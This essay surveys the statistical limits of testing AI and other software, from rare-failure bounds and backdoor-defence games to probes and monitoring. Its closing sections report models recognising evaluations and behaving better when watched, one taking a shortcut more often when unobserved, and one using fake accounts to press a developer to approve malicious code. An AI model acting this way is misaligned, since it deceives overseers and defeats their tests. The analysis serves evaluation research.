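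The method can fail on fine-tuned language models because copies of one pretrained model can be too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that it works if the copies start with different random weights in their final layer. All the language models the paper tested, from GPT-2 to Llama, fell on the same accuracy line.

### Newer language models

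A model that does well on one shifted test may do poorly on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models to judge whether one sentence implies another, then tested them on seven other data sets. The largest OPT model scored 96% on its standard test, 86% on one of the other data sets and 50%, no better than chance, on another.

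They also followed each model through training and removed the part of every score that the standard score could explain. What remained on two shifted tests could rise and fall together or move in opposite directions, depending on the model. D'Amour and colleagues had found similarly weak relations between their stress tests. A good score on misspelled text therefore doesn't show how well a model handles negation, which has to be tested separately.

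Seeds still matter in recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition system with a two-billion-weight language model on 460 hours of clear recordings. They did this six times from the same starting weights, using a different seed each time. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the share of words the system got wrong differed by only 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On recordings from a different collection, it differed by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first test did worst. For Black speakers in a third collection, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual margin of error for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

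A version with eight billion weights and only three seeds had a spread of 2.66 points on the different collection. Even allowing for the small number of seeds, the variation was roughly half as large. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, also found that the predictions of larger models from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones.

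The variety of the training data may matter more than the amount. Ginjala and colleagues found that going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech increased the variation between seeds, whereas going to 960 hours with more varied speech reduced it. A comparison that changed only the variety also suggested that more varied data reduces this variation, but six seeds were too few to establish the effect.

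*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) offers stronger evidence on this point. The study trained models on rule-based sequences in which, at the strongest setting, particular symbols always played particular roles. A model could learn the rule or just learn which role each symbol played. Models trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed when the test reversed the roles. Those with a larger vocabulary generalised well, although their training data tied symbols to roles just as strictly.

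CoinRun's training levels were varied too, but the agents did not learn to look for the coin. A wider vocabulary helped, perhaps because it makes it harder to learn separately how each symbol is used, but adding more levels with the coin at the end does not make "go right" any harder to learn.

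## A model that fails only on inputs the test almost never contains

The CoinRun agents failed when the coin was somewhere new, and a few levels with the coin elsewhere were enough to expose them. Suppose instead that a test draws its inputs from exactly the conditions of use, but the inputs on which the model fails make up only one in a million. The chance that 100,000 random tests miss all of them is

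(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about ln 20 × 1,000,000, or three million tests.

The clean test gives a correct bound on the population error. By the rule of three, 100,000 tests without a failure put the error below 0.003%, and the true error is well below that. But 0.003% may not be low enough. At an error rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would fail 100 times a day, and the test does not rule out 3,000 failures a day. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure, since deleting a customer's files does far more harm than misspelling a name.

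A clean record also predicts less than it may seem to. Suppose someone knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next n inputs are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about 50% for any large n. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that we can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

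### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers met this limit long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software for uses such as aircraft control, which usually had to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion per mission. At one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for one failure. To distinguish such a system reliably from one that fails ten times as often, they would need about three failures, which would take 342 years on average.

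Cars fail more often than that, but still too rarely for test drives. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The same rule gives these figures for other failure rates:

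| Failure | Rate | Failure-free testing needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 1 per million prompts | 3 million prompts |
| Reported injury in a car | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Death in a car | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Life-critical software | 1 per 10 billion hours | 3.4 million years for one copy |

These are minimum figures, because a real fleet will have some fatal crashes. Measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Measuring a safer fleet's death rate to the same precision would take even longer.

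The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini makes this point in a mailing-list message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A software update changes the car, so strictly speaking the miles driven before it no longer count unless someone can argue that the update did no harm. Developers often replace language models within months.

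Language models have an advantage in testing because a developer can run many copies side by side on three million prompts. Running faster than real time helps little with aircraft controls, which typically process ten or more inputs per second anyway. Judging the three million answers is harder than producing them, and Butler and Finelli had already warned that checking whether a program's answer is correct can take much longer than computing it.

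### Two models with the same test record

So far the failing inputs have been as rare in use as in the test. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) asks what a test can show if such inputs are more common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, while a customer in a snowy region may drive in snow on almost every trip.

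Let ε be the share of failing inputs in the test and δ their share in use. A safe model never does harm. An unsafe model behaves identically except on the failing inputs, where it does extra harm L, on a scale from 0 to 1. The safe model's risk in use is 0 and the unsafe model's is δL.

With probability (1 − ε)^m, a test of m random inputs contains no failing input. The two models then produce the same record, so any method of estimating risk from the record gives the same number for both. The true risks are δL apart, so that number must be at least δL/2 away from one of them. Srivastava's theorem allows for the chance that the test does hit a failing input. For at least one of the two models, the average error of any estimate is at least

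(δL/4)·(1 − ε)^m

The divisor is 4 because his proof uses only whether an estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. Adding up the distances directly, as above, gives a divisor of 2.

Suppose the failing inputs make up one in a million test inputs and 10% of inputs in use, and the unsafe model always fails on them, so L = 1. After 100,000 tests, Srivastava's formula gives an error of at least 2.3 percentage points, and the direct argument gives at least 4.5. An estimator that ignores the test and always answers "5%" is off by 5 points for either model. So 100,000 test results reduce the worst-case error by at most half a point.

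There is a 96% chance that 30 random inputs from actual use would include at least one on which the model fails. But the developer may have no inputs from actual use before release, and afterwards the failures affect real users.

A rise in the share of failing inputs from one in a million to 10% needs an explanation, because Srivastava shows that it won't happen if those inputs are scattered at random. Suppose every possible input has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing. Then on average one in a million inputs will fail whatever people use the model for, as in the test. Testers who choose each input based on earlier answers do no better at finding these failures, but there is also much less to find. The lower limit on the error of their estimates falls to (εL/4)·(1 − mε), which in this example is less than one in a million.

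A large gap therefore requires some link between the failing inputs and the conditions of use. In Srivastava's formal version, the link is privileged knowledge that lets someone recognise or supply the failing inputs when the evaluator cannot. Snow can also be the link, but it involves no secret, so a tester who thinks of it can test in snow. Srivastava stresses that his theorems concern worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary training produces them.

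### Judging one input as it arrives

Guarding a model in use is easier than testing it, because the suspicious input is already there, whereas a tester has to find failing inputs among all possible ones. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the guarding task as a game. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that alters its behaviour on a particular input, called the *trigger*, and almost nowhere else.

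1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original rule from a known hypothesis class.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second rule from the class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may disagree with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original rule with an ordinary random input, or the altered rule with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole rule and see its answers on other random inputs.

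With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to the VC dimension times ε. When that product is too large, the defender can do no better than guess.

The defender can win by learning from the rule's answers on other inputs, predicting what the answer on the suspicious input should be, and comparing that with the rule's actual answer. For example, half-spaces on 100 bits have a VC dimension of 101. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 100,000 inputs has at most a 10% chance of containing one where the two rules disagree. If it contains none, a known method predicts the original rule's answer on a random input with an error of about 0.1%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, so a few contaminated samples do no harm. With enough repetitions, the defender loses no more than about 0.3% of the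 time.

The strategy fails for classes that can fit any labelling. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs, the class can label them in every possible way, and coin flips decide the original labels. Changing one label affects only 1/d of the inputs and produces another random labelling, so nobody can tell that it was altered, even if they can see the complete rule. The small Inception network fitted random labels on 50,000 photographs, so for networks like it we should not expect a guarantee against a change that affects one photograph in 50,000.

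The guarantee also depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose the original rule after seeing the trigger, even a class with a VC dimension of 1 would be impossible to defend. One such class has a rule for each string, which answers 1 on that string and 0 on all others. The attacker could start with the rule for the trigger and replace it with the rule for another random string. The defender would then see a typical rule answering 0 on a typical string, which is also what an honest pair looks like.

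Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a defender with a full description of the model still cannot efficiently find some altered behaviour. But defence can also be easier than learning. A *decision tree* checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. For trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once.

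An answer that a tree reaches after k questions applies to a share 1/2^k of all strings. If the original tree reaches its answer for the trigger after k questions and the altered tree after j, the two trees disagree on at least a share 1/2^(k+j) of strings. This share can be below one in a million only if k + j is at least 20. A tree with 50 possible answers needs ten or more questions on fewer than 5% of random inputs, so k is almost always at most nine and j at least eleven. An answer that took eleven or more questions is therefore suspicious, and an unaltered tree of this size gives one less than 2.5% of the time.

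### Extrapolating from near-failures

Counting failures wastes information if some of the successes were close calls. Butler and Finelli examined an early attempt to use such information, in which engineers record how the failure rate falls with each bug fix and then extrapolate the trend. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.077% after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, with each fix reducing the rate about fourfold.

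The line predicts that it would take 23 fixes to reach the failure rate that life-critical use requires, about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of real-time testing. For five other programs, the figure was between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The extrapolation may be correct, but it doesn't save enough time to be useful.

A more promising method leaves the model unchanged and extrapolates across inputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, so testers can measure how likely a harmful answer was even when the model didn't give it. Suppose each prompt gets a score for how close the model came to failing, and a score above 6 is a failure. Of 10,000 test prompts, 1,000 score above 1, 100 score above 2 and 10 score above 3. If each further point keeps dividing the number by ten, one prompt in a million will score above 6,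 so the testers can forecast the failure rate without having seen a failure.

Small errors in the trend matter. If the number falls by a factor of eight per point beyond a score of 3, failures are about twice as common as forecast. The larger risk is that failures have a different cause from near-failures, in which case extrapolation doesn't work. Srivastava's two models behave identically on every non-failing input, so their near-failure scores on those inputs are the same, and both get the same forecast.

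Testers can partly check this assumption. A team that fits its trend to 10,000 prompts can run a million more and see whether the forecast holds there. Beyond the largest test it can run, the team is again assuming that the trend continues. Butler and Finelli say this limit applies to all reliability models, because experiments with moderately reliable software cannot establish that a model is accurate for extremely reliable software.

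Near-failures can also show where to test. Suppose they cluster in one topic that makes up one in 10,000 prompts, and the model fails on 1% of prompts about it, which is one failure per million prompts overall. A thousand prompts on the topic would produce about ten failures, whereas finding one with random prompts would take a million on average. But this method finds only the failures within that topic, and the testers must separately measure how common the topic is in use.

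### Estimates from a model's internals

We can calculate a small decision tree's failure rate from its paths, without running any tests. A harmful answer that comes after 20 questions applies to exactly one random string in 1,048,576, and adding up the shares of all the harmful answers gives the failure rate. A large neural network has no such list of paths, so a similar calculation needs an approximation of how its internal values vary. The approximation matters most for extreme values, which ordinary samples hardly ever contain.

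Srivastava considers a less ambitious use of internals. A *probe* is a classifier that reads a model's internal values, in this case to detect whether an input has activated the harmful behaviour. Suppose a probe detects 90% of such inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If p is the share of harmful inputs in use and q is the share the probe flags, then

q = 0.90p + 0.01(1 − p), so p = (q − 0.01)/0.89

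If the probe flags 1.89% of inputs in use, the estimate of p is therefore 1%. About 23,000 unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate p to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

Srivastava's estimate of p is sound, but the proof of the sample size for estimating the overall risk contains a mistake. Its formula for the average harm on each kind of input leaves out how common that kind is. If activating inputs are 1% of all inputs, and the model always does harm on them and never otherwise, the true risk is 1%, but the formula gives about −5%, even with unlimited data.

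That estimate still depends on knowing the probe's two error rates in the conditions of use, and it isn't suited to very rare events. If only one input in a million activates the behaviour, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms and about one correct flag per million inputs. Distinguishing that one correct flag from random variation in the number of false alarms would take tens of billions of inputs, and the false-alarm rate would have to be known to better than one part in a million. A probe can show that a behaviour rare in testing has become common in use, which is the case where Srivastava's lower bound is large.

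### Monitoring in use

Monitoring uses the inputs people really send, so it draws on the right distribution. It can also collect far more data than any test, because it continues for as long as the model is in use. But it depends on recognising failures when they happen.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and fails on 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of other answers will raise about 100,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones each day. If a second monitor with the same error rates checks only the flagged answers, and the two make their mistakes independently, about 100 false alarms and 81 correct ones remain, few enough for people to read.

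Independence is a strong assumption, though. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who compared 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average. If they had failed independently, any two would have failed together on about one input in two million, but shared failures were much more common. Image classifiers also tend to make the same mistakes, so two monitors built from similar language models may overlook the same failures.

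Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews its models' work afterwards from measures that block an action before it takes effect. Reviewing afterwards can be slower and more thorough, and it is good enough if someone can undo the damage. But if the action is irreversible, learning the failure rate from the first failure is too late to prevent that damage.

### Models that recognise tests

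A model that can tell a test from ordinary use provides the link that Srivastava's argument requires. If it misbehaves only when nothing suggests a test, the inputs on which it fails may be almost absent from the test but make up most of the inputs it receives in use. The model doesn't need a secret key to recognise a test, since artificial names or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave may be enough. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

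Recent models recognise many tests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had investigators examine the model's internal values during automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript. The model's awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, we can't tell how far to correct the test results.

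An experiment can measure the effect by changing only what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an added line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a couple of days' work with one task and one added line, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The 34% may also underestimate the rate in real use, since the model may have suspected a test even without the line.

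Better behaviour in a newer model is therefore hard to interpret. In a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Retesting the newer models in the same setting could not settle this, because they would be expected to score well under either explanation.

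Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes *misalignment* (harmful aims or tendencies that the developer did not intend) that affects a model's behaviour in all contexts from misalignment that appears only in some. It lists as limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Its previous rating was "very low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

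METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

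METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. In Srivastava's formula, this is an argument that L is small, because a model that cannot do great damage poses little risk even if it fails often. The argument doesn't require anyone to find the failing inputs, but it weakens as models become more capable.
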